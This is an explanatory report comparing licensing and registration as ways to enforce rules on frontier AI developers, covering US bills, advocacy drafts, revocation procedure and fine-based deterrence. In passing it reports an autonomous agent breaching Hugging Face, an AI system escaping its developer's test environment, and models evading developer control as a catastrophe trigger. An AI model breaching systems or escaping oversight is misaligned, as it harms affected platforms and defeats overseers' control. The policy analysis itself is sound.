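# Enforcement powers in proposals to license or register frontier AI developers

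## Licences, registration and the tools a regulator can use

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. None of them needs a US federal licence to train or release a model, but some states impose other requirements. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report incidents, New York requires similar disclosures and has created an oversight office, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). None of the three states requires developers to get a regulator's approval first.

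More far-reaching proposals would require developers to register with a regulator or hold a licence, and would let the regulator impose sanctions. The idea had early support in 2023, when OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It then lost support. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and later state bills omitted that duty. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, concluded that the shutdown provision had lost support.

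That judgement was out of date within weeks. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let a federal department order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On the same day, other members introduced a second bill that included a halt power.

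### Permission and notice

Registration requires a company to identify itself to the regulator and file information. Licensing requires a company to apply for permission and not start until the regulator agrees. The regulator can refuse, attach conditions, and later suspend or revoke the licence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the two July bills, contains both devices. Section 4(k) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement lists little more than the company's name, addresses, main owners and three contact persons. Because section 4(k) gives the department no ground to refuse a truthful and complete statement, the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. The developer pays a fee when it files and owes a penalty for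 each day it fails to file.

The bill requires a licence for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors of how well developers control their risks, but not for the developers themselves. Commerce may license an IVO only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments. It must revoke the licence if, for example, the plan is found to be materially misleading or new technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete. Commerce could therefore end an IVO's business by revoking its licence, but would need a separate power to stop a developer.

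Licensing and registration have opposite defaults. Where the law requires a licence, a model cannot go ahead until the applicant has shown that it meets the standard. Under registration, the model goes ahead while the regulator is undecided, and the government has to find a violation, choose a sanction and defend it. Withdrawing a licence also makes it unlawful to continue the activity, whether or not anyone can prove that the next model is dangerous. Registration doesn't give the regulator this power, because it involves no permission that could be withdrawn.

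The labels are unreliable, though, so it is more useful to check whether the regulator can refuse permission at the start or revoke it later. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's *registration*, which in effect ends public trading in its stock. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies must proceed, includes registrations in its definition of a licence. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in 2023 calls for a "licensing regime" under which companies would "register".

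Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one, which resembles the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before a test flight. Either licence could cover the activity or the company. The effect of withdrawing a licence depends on what it covers, so a developer that loses only its deployment licence may still train models and use them internally.

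### From a warning to the loss of a licence

Regulators seldom begin with the heaviest sanction they have. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the standard account of how they escalate in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew the sanctions as a pyramid, wide at the base because most cases end there:

1. Persuasion: an official explains the rule and asks the company to correct the fault.
2. Warning letter: the regulator puts the violation in writing and states what will follow if it continues.
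3. Civil penalty: the company pays a sum to the state, without a criminal conviction.
4. Criminal penalty: a court convicts the company or its managers, and may fine the company or imprison the managers.
5. Suspension: the company must stop the licensed activity until the regulator restores its licence.
6. Revocation: the company loses its permission permanently.

A conviction ranks below a suspension because it is often the lighter penalty for a large company, which can pay a fine and continue trading but must stop without a licence.

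The regulator moves to harsher sanctions when a company resists and returns to milder ones when it cooperates. The harshest sanction is useful mainly as a threat that makes companies more responsive to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator with only the harshest sanction is weak, because companies know that it will not close a business over a late report. Anderljung and colleagues would include publicity among the milder sanctions, as financial regulators do when they publish their decisions on market abuse. They reserve exclusion from the market for egregious cases, such as a company that repeatedly releases models that greatly help cybercriminals, leading to billions of dollars in damage, while ignoring a regulator's explicit instructions.

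Without a licence, a regulator has nothing to suspend or revoke. Penalties are then the strongest sanction in a scheme of registration and fines, unless the legislature creates a substitute. An emergency order to stop or restrict a model for a limited time, issued before any full hearing, can substitute for suspension. The legislature can also allow a regulator to exclude people from a role that requires no licence. US law, for example, allows the Securities and Exchange Commission to bar individuals from serving as directors of public companies.

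The pyramid only partly fits frontier AI. It assumes repeated encounters in which the regulator can watch how the company reacts, which suits violations such as missing paperwork or weak documentation. Where a single incident could kill dozens of people, there may be no second encounter, and a regulator would need some way to start with sanctions near the top of the pyramid.

### Orders, injunctions and prosecutions

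An agency's own order is usually the quickest way to stop something. Once officials make the finding their statute requires, the order can take effect immediately. In January 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. The company can challenge the order in court afterwards, but the judge normally considers whether the agency's finding was reasonable on the evidence before it, which is easier to show than that the finding was right. Licence holders get some extra protection under the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires an agency to give them written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence. The agency may skip this step if the violation was wilful or public safety requires it.

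An injunction is a court order, so the government must sue and persuade a judge before a developer has to stop. In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, initially for 14 days. A preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial, commonly takes weeks to get. The government must show that it will probably win the case and that irreparable harm is likely in the meantime, and the judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. At trial, the government must prove the facts on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Fines often require going to court too. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury, so the SEC cannot impose those penalties through its own judges.

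Prosecution is the slowest route and has the strictest standard of proof. The government must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious offences it must also prove what the accused knew or intended. That takes months at best and often years. An indictment does not by itself halt a training run. A company treats a fine as a cost, but criminal law also reaches individuals, who can go to prison.

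American proposals differ on whether the Commerce Department can act on its own or must go to a judge. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A draft bill from Anthropic would instead require Commerce to go to a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Crowell & Moring also reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

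### When a risk counts as catastrophic

A power to halt a model needs a trigger, and most current US texts use roughly the same one: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. In the FRONTIER Act these figures describe a foreseeable and material risk, so the harm need not have happened. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

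- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- It carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count towards the billion.

Anthropic's draft keeps the figures but requires the danger to be both foreseeable and imminent. Business Today gives a shorter list of causes: cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developer's controls. The other July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a lower threshold and would let the government act after an incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill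 Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. CSIS found that European law also covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, while US state bills count only casualties (with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths) and monetary damage.

None of the AI incidents that Business Today reviewed in its report on the draft caused casualties or damage on the scale of the US threshold. A regulator invoking a risk-based trigger would therefore be acting on a forecast, and would have to build its case from test results and the developer's disclosures.

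These rules apply only above certain size thresholds. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must register if they have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The duty to hire an IVO applies only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

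### The main designs

The debate draws on the white paper, the Senate framework, the two House bills, Anthropic's draft, and texts from two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Policy in Washington and ControlAI in London. The European Union's AI Act is the only design in force. It requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, but they need not wait for its approval, and no general-purpose model needs a licence.

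| Design | Author | Date and legal status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | Anderljung and colleagues | 2023; white paper | Safety standards, reporting and ways to secure compliance |
| Bipartisan framework | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | 2023; outline without bill text | An independent body to license makers of advanced models |
| Model laws | Center for AI Policy | 2024 and 2025; advocacy drafts | Federal oversight of frontier AI, built in 2024 around permits |
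| Licensing brief | ControlAI | Advocacy paper, no legal force | Licences for the most powerful AI development |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | July 2026; bill in committee | Registration, reporting and outside assessment of developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Representatives Lieu and Moran | July 2026; bill in committee | A working means to shut down the most powerful systems |
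| Draft federal bill | Anthropic | Reported October 2026; not introduced | Federal safety rules, with halts only by court order |
| EU AI Act | European Union | 2024; in force | Common rules for AI systems and models on the EU market |

### Congress in December 2026

Neither House bill had left committee, according to reports up to the start of December. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of changes that would preserve stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate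 safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes.

The AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, who wrote the bill, wants it passed before this Congress ends and will join the House Democratic leadership in January. Anthropic's draft bill has no bill number. The company confirmed in mid-October that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

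Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new Congress would be more receptive, because Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. President Trump can still veto what they pass, and Crowell & Moring expect divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On 2 December Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

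Some newer proposals go well beyond registration. The National AI Charter Act outlined by Representative Pramila Jayapal would in effect license AI companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that they would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and that those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress.

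## The case for a licence that can be refused, suspended or revoked

Supporters of licensing argue that a fine or prosecution comes after a violation, and usually after the harm too. If someone has already released an engineered virus with a model's help, or stolen and copied the model, punishing the developer doesn't undo the harm. Under a licensing system, the regulator can refuse permission before any of this happens. Anderljung and colleagues present licensing as the preventive alternative to penalising companies after the fact.

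*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, finds a precedent in drug law. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of a strep drug that had been tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, but more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to object, however, and the drug could go on sale if it did not. A 1962 law extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA's actual approval.

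A rich company can absorb a fine, but losing its licence means losing revenue, and customers who move to a rival may not come back. Legislators also don't have to estimate the right penalty in advance, because the loss grows with the business.

Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and milder regulation looks inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the models of that time might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Their argument therefore depends on how dangerous current models are, and people who accept it can still disagree about whether licensing is warranted yet.

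### Permission to train and permission to release

A licence that covers only release would miss risks that arise before release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before its developer deploys it, and that developers use models internally and show them to paid testers well before launch. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer sells only what the model produces. Anderljung and colleagues therefore propose a separate development licence. Its conditions could include security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run, with subsidies so that smaller organisations can afford to comply. They compare the licence to the federal programme for dangerous germs and toxins, under which laboratories must register, screen the people who have access, and admit inspectors.

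The proposals cite banking as a precedent for revoking licences. Banks in the European Union need a licence to operate, and supervisors can revoke it under certain conditions. Revocation ends the bank's whole business. Losing a licence for a single AI model would do less damage to a developer, so a regulator may be more willing to revoke it.

When a developer applies for a training licence, there is no model to examine yet. *Certified Safe* deals with this by splitting the decision into stages. Any model that will use more than some large amount of computation enters the process before training starts. The developer describes the model, gives a timeline and estimates how its capabilities will grow, and the regulator checks the agreed security measures before it authorises training. While training runs under monitoring, the two sides draw up a "certification basis", a list of requirements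 for legal deployment with an experiment to test each one. The developer then performs the experiments, and if the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that states how the developer may use the model and what safety measures must continue.

The regulator can therefore refuse twice, once before most of the money goes into the training run and once before release. The scheme is weakest between training and release, when the developer has a finished model on its servers and could deploy it without approval, for instance inside the company. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment first among five main difficulties.

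The advocacy group ControlAI would go further. Its training licence begins at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and its regulator could also enforce outright prohibitions on models below that threshold. One prohibition covers AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and another covers systems whose developers cannot make a robust safety case for their dangerous capabilities. A developer could in principle avoid the second prohibition with enough evidence, but not the first. For that class of system the licence becomes a ban, and the dispute is over whether anyone should build such systems.

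### Who decides, and on what grounds

The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 is about a page long. An independent oversight body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would keep their licences only if they maintained programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework does not explain how the body would revoke a licence or who would hear an appeal. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), complained in 2025 that the senators had never published legislation to supply the details.

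CAIP wrote a complete model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. According to *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause commentary by Zvi, a blogger who supports most of the act's aims, the text exempts models trained on fewer than 10^24 operations. Above that threshold, a developer must register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report the result. The model then counts as "high-concern", and the developer needs permits from a new federal agency.

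The four permits cover hardware, training, holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Each is narrow: a training permit covers one system with the features the developer declared in advance, and a deployment permit covers one final version for one set of users. A substantial change to either requires a new application. The agency could attach conditions, such as outside audits, caps on computing power or compulsory insurance. A two-page fast-track form would be available for specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection.

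Three human judges, chosen at random from the agency head's appointees, would decide each application within 60 days. Private technical evaluators would help them score it against rubrics that the agency would periodically revise. For a training permit, the judges would ask, among other things, whether the developer has a theory that predicts the model's capabilities, what the developer will do if the predictions fail, and how it will keep the model from escaping during training. For deployment, they would want evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, and a plan to monitor it and shut it down. They would also weigh the danger that the model could spread by itself or help someone make a biological weapon.

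A developer can appeal an unfavourable decision to a fixed appeal board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Zvi thinks this is backwards because the worst error here is approving a dangerous model, yet the developer gets several attempts. Criminal defendants are protected by appeals because convicting the innocent is considered the worst error in criminal law. The draft does give a second official inside the agency legal standing to challenge the agency's head for not being cautious enough. The president could also suspend permits in a declared emergency, and training a model after a refusal would be a felony.

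CAIP rewrote its proposed law a year later. Green-Lowe described the new version as friendlier to Republicans, with more work for private auditors and less for "bureaucracy and administrative law". The new version (Center for AI Policy, 2025) would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Other developers would need an independent auditor to certify that a model has adequate safeguards against catastrophe before applying for a deployment permit. A federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing the permit.

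Green-Lowe argues for the change mostly because it would give auditors more bargaining power. Auditors today work by invitation. Many see only a preview of the model, which may be less capable than the version on sale, and they often have to hurry. If a developer could not release a model without a satisfactory report, its auditor could insist on proper access. The office would strengthen the auditor's position further because it could block a model if the audit looked inadequate.

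This last power distinguishes the Center for AI Policy's text from the FRONTIER Act, which licenses private assessors but not developers. Under the Center's text, a developer with a favourable audit still needs the regulator's approval. The Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) concedes that the text was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress at the time, but also calls it something like the minimum needed for a reasonable chance of survival.

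### Deployment tied to federal testing

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that is milder than their earlier framework. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department any information it requested, which could include the code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model commercially without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

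A developer complies with the bill by taking part in the tests and cooperating, and the model doesn't have to reach any set score, so the ban on deployment is less like a licence than it looks. If the tests went badly, the department could report the result and recommend legislation, but the developer could still release the model. The fine of a million dollars a day comes to $365 million a year, about 7% of revenue for a company at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold of $5 billion. A larger company could pay that to avoid giving the government its weights, and supporters of revocable licences would call this a clear example of their problem with fines.

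An earlier Senate bill did allow for refusal. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced that December, would have set up an office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited the deployment of risky ones, according to its entry in AGORA (2024), a database of AI legislation. The bill lapsed with that Congress. Green-Lowe still thought it too narrow, because it covered help with weapons of mass destruction but not models that act against their developers' intentions.

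### How a revocation would run

Suppose a developer holds a deployment licence on condition that its model refuses to help with biological weapons. Six months after launch, the regulator learns that users can get round the refusals with a simple trick.

The regulator would normally begin by giving the developer written notice and a chance to comply, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)). A developer that repairs a faulty safeguard within a week may well keep its licence. A weapons risk would probably fall under the Act's public-safety exception, but that exception only lets the regulator skip the notice and the chance to comply, and the developer would still get a hearing.

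The licensing statute determines what sort of hearing a licence holder gets. If Congress has called for a decision "on the record", the case goes to an administrative law judge, with evidence and cross-examination, and the regulator has to prove its grounds on the balance of probabilities. Without those words, the regulator can often use a simpler and quicker procedure. Either procedure must meet a constitutional minimum, because under Supreme Court precedent the state cannot take away a licence that someone depends on for a living without due process. The hearing can sometimes come after the suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court held that the state could suspend a racehorse trainer's licence without a prior hearing after his horse failed a drug test, but that it owed him a prompt hearing afterwards.

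After the agency's final decision, the developer can go to court. Judges will overturn a revocation that is arbitrary or lacks substantial evidence, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. If the statute left a word like "safe" undefined, the court would therefore make part of the decision. The developer will also ask the judge to pause the revocation until the case ends, arguing that it could not win back customers lost in the meantime.

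Unless the regulator suspends the licence, the model stays in use during revocation proceedings. Waiting for the licence to expire would not be faster, because section 558(c) keeps it in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. In drug regulation, withdrawal can take years. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena, a treatment to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 after a large trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until the final decision in April 2023. AI developers could release several generations of models in two and a half years. A licensing law meant to act before harm occurs therefore needs an express power to suspend a licence immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

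Once the developer loses, it can cut off outside users within hours if it runs the model on its own servers. But it still has the weights, and its own staff can go on using them. CAIP's separate permit for holding weights would address this, because a developer that lost that permit too could not lawfully keep the model.

### Permission without standards

Lawyers and computer scientists object most strongly that a regulator cannot fairly withdraw a licence for unsafety when nobody can say how safe a model must be. Neel Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that licensing is feasible while experts have no agreed way to measure the risks it should control. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell reach a related conclusion in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A drug is a fixed molecule whose harms doctors can count, but a frontier model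 is hard even to define as a product, since other companies adapt it and connect it to tools, and nobody has data on the worst harms.

CAIP's 2024 text shows how hard it is to define the product. A developer needs a new training permit if it adds "features", and Zvi could not tell whether a new button in the user interface would count. He was more troubled that the judges may score an applicant's reputation. Following the rules would then not guarantee a permit, and an administration could refuse a developer it disliked. He doesn't think the problem has a clean solution, because determined companies can game fixed rules and officials can abuse discretion.

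*Certified Safe* proposes writing the requirements for each model before the test, with the developer involved, so that both parties know what would count as failure. This is the best reply I'd expect from this side of the debate.

The developer could then hardly call a refusal arbitrary. But the proposal lists five main difficulties, and two of them are writing a complete list of requirements and finding experiments that reliably demonstrate each one. As things stand, a regulator could fairly revoke a licence for breach of a concrete condition, such as a missing audit or poor security, but would find it much harder to defend revoking one because the model is too dangerous.

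Events in 2026 illustrated the objection. President Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such models in early August but kept it secret. That month the policy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

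The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, warns that officials could favour political friends in the future. Officials did withdraw models that the public was already using, quickly and without a licensing statute. Opponents of licensing can cite the secrecy as proof of where discretion leads. Supporters can answer that the government will block models anyway, and that a statute could at least force it to publish its reasons and defend them in court. The Center for American Progress takes the second view and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

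Vague standards also carry a constitutional risk. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called CAIP's 2024 text an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", the legal term for censorship before publication. The Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing a model is speech. If it is, a licensing law would face strict precedents. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Court required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge, and it has also struck down permit schemes that let officials refuse for any reason. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the lawsuits such laws would attract, also lists administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment as likely grounds for challenge, but concludes that lawmakers can regulate effectively if they plan for these lawsuits. These legal risks favour short deadlines and specific conditions over a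 general test of safety or reputation.

### Who captures whom

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. Licensing makes this more tempting because it keeps out competitors as well as dangers. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 made critics suspicious because a rich developer can afford a compliance department that a new rival cannot.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the risk of regulatory capture and attribute part of it to officials knowing less than the industry and so relying on it. Their remedies include waiting periods before former officials can join regulated companies, rotation of staff and a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. CAIP's 2024 text has strict versions of some of these. Senior officials could not own AI-related stock, could not have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not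 lobby for three years after leaving. Zvi worries that this is too harsh. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, so rules that protect the agency's independence may also deprive it of expertise. CAIP tried to compensate with faster hiring and salaries of up to 150% of the usual base.

Aviation shows that an approval system can have a superb average record and still fail on the one product where the regulator trusted the manufacturer too much. *Certified Safe* chose the FAA as its model because American commercial aviation had seen only two fatalities since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. That record predates the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, although aircraft certification was not the issue there. More importantly, it leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia,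 which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified that aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. CAIP's move towards private auditors in 2025 raises a similar risk, which is a reason to keep the regulator's own power to refuse a licence.

Size thresholds such as CAIP's $1 billion exemption protect start-ups, but they do little for a newcomer that grows large enough to compete, which is when an incumbent would want the licence to be hard to get.

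### Models that a regulator cannot take back

Revocation depends on the developer still being able to withdraw the model. Once the developer has published the weights, revoking its licence does not affect people who have already downloaded them. By Zvi's count, an open model fails five of the eight deployment criteria in CAIP's 2024 rubrics, because nobody can trace its users, monitor them or switch the model off, and users can train away its safeguards. He concludes that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal. CAIP's draft does not say this, but directs judges to consider both the benefits of open development and the risk that a model may be impossible to recall, and forbids automatic refusals.

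If nobody can undo the release of an open model's weights, the only useful licensing decision comes before release. Supporters of licensing can fairly count this in their favour, but it also means that a regulator would have to rely on its power to refuse a licence, because revoking one after release would achieve almost nothing. A US licence also would not cover everyone who might publish weights. The Center for American Progress counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among frontier developers. A US regulator could forbid American companies to offer these developers' models, but could not stop the developers from training them.

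A regulator can have a closed model switched off, but may not dare to if hospitals, banks and government departments depend on it. Developers would know this, so the threat would deter them least when they were most powerful. The removal of Mythos and Fable in June shows that a government will sometimes act anyway, but it was a weak test because Anthropic had announced Mythos only in April and few organisations could have come to depend on it.

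Bank regulators have partly solved the same problem. When a US bank fails, the authorities usually arrange for another bank to take over its deposits, often over a weekend, so that customers keep their accounts while the owners lose the business. A licence for a frontier model could likewise require the developer to prepare for customers to move to a rival's model, though moving software between models takes more work than moving a deposit. Separate permits for training and for operating models would be simpler. The regulator could suspend permission to train the next model while hospitals and other customers kept using the current one. The developer would fall further behind its competitors each month the suspension lasted.

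## The case for registration backed by fines

Supporters of registration object to licensing because a regulator would first have to decide whether a model is safe enough to license, and experts have no agreed way to measure that. They can still concede that a suspended licence usually hurts a developer more than a fine does. Under registration, a developer would identify itself to the government, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan and report what goes wrong. It could train or release a model without permission, but would face fines if it neglected any of these duties.

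US securities law has used a roughly similar registration system since 1933. A company that sells shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff review the disclosures but do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. Some states had gone further and let officials block share issues they thought unsound, but Congress chose disclosure instead. The comparison is a little generous to AI developers, because investors can read a filing and decide whether to take the risk, whereas the victims of an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model.

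Supporters also think disclosure would help the government learn. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued in a July statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that incidents like an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that month shouldn't stay secret. In comments carried by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now called the bill imperfect but the strongest federal bill on frontier AI so far.

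### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any risk assessments. They must also tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they have reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, such as theft of the weights or loss of control over a model.
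- **Large frontier developers** also meet the registration threshold of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, counting affiliates. They must register, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", pay for an annual compliance audit, and regularly send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.
- **Very large frontier developers**, those above the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, must also retain an IVO, one of the bill's licensed private assessors.

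The bottom tier has no revenue test, so it covers a start-up that trains a huge model before it has sold anything. The Commerce Department may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The scheme centres on the framework, in which a developer sets out which capabilities it would treat as potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them, how it protects its weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Commerce would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. The developer would write any further rules itself, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to follow them, so a company that promised to run a certain test before every release and then skipped it would be breaking federal law.

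A developer that writes lax thresholds and keeps to them may not have broken any rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, complains that the bill lets developers decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. The IVO provisions have a similar gap. After an IVO recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Under Section 5, a developer can be fined for failing to reply, but rejecting the corrections is not on the list of violations. The power to order corrections that Trahan outlined in November would close this gap, but it would also make the bill somewhat closer to licensing.

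### What a violation costs

Sections 4 and 5 of the FRONTIER Act set a maximum of $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. Failure to register has its own, much lower penalty of $10,000 a day. That comes to $3.65 million a year, for companies that by definition have spent at least $1 billion on AI. (A developer that defied an emergency order would owe up to $10 million a day.)

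The bill's better tool against an unregistered developer is an injunction. The US Attorney General can ask a court for one to enforce section 4(k), and a judge could then order the company to stop training until it files. A company that ignored the order would be in contempt of court, which would bring further fines and possibly jail for its managers.

Commerce cannot collect any of this money itself. Either the US Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports must sue. A state normally has to notify the federal government first. It cannot sue over violations already covered by a pending federal suit, and if the federal suit comes second, the state's case on the same violations is paused while the federal one is pending. State enforcement would help if the Justice Department were too busy to sue, but the department could still protect a developer by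 filing its own suit and settling for a small sum. The state could then resume its case only if the federal claims ended without a binding decision on the merits.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company weighs what it gains from a violation against the fine it expects to pay. Let G be the gain, F the fine, and p the chance that the government catches and punishes the company. The fine deters if

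p × F ≥ G, or equivalently F ≥ G / p.

Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by skipping a safety test and launching ahead of a rival, and has a one in four chance of being caught and punished. To deter it, the fine must reach $1 billion / 0.25, or $4 billion. A fine of $1 million a day would take 4,000 days, almost 11 years, to reach that amount.

The government ordinarily could not collect penalties for 4,000 days of violation. A general federal statute gives it five years to sue for a civil penalty (28 U.S.C. § 2462), and in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) the Supreme Court held that the period starts when a fraud occurs, even if the government discovers it later. For one hidden violation, a suit could therefore cover about 1,826 days and recover at most roughly $1.8 billion. But a developer that skipped a test, published a false report and kept information from its IVO might owe $3 million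 a day for the three violations, which would total $4 billion after about three years and eight months.

The same arithmetic shows how other laws compare. For the daily fines, the last column assumes a violation that lasts a year.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred if p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 a day | $0.9 million |
| FRONTIER Act, other duties in sections 4 and 5 | $1 million per violation per day | $91 million |
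| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $250,000 |
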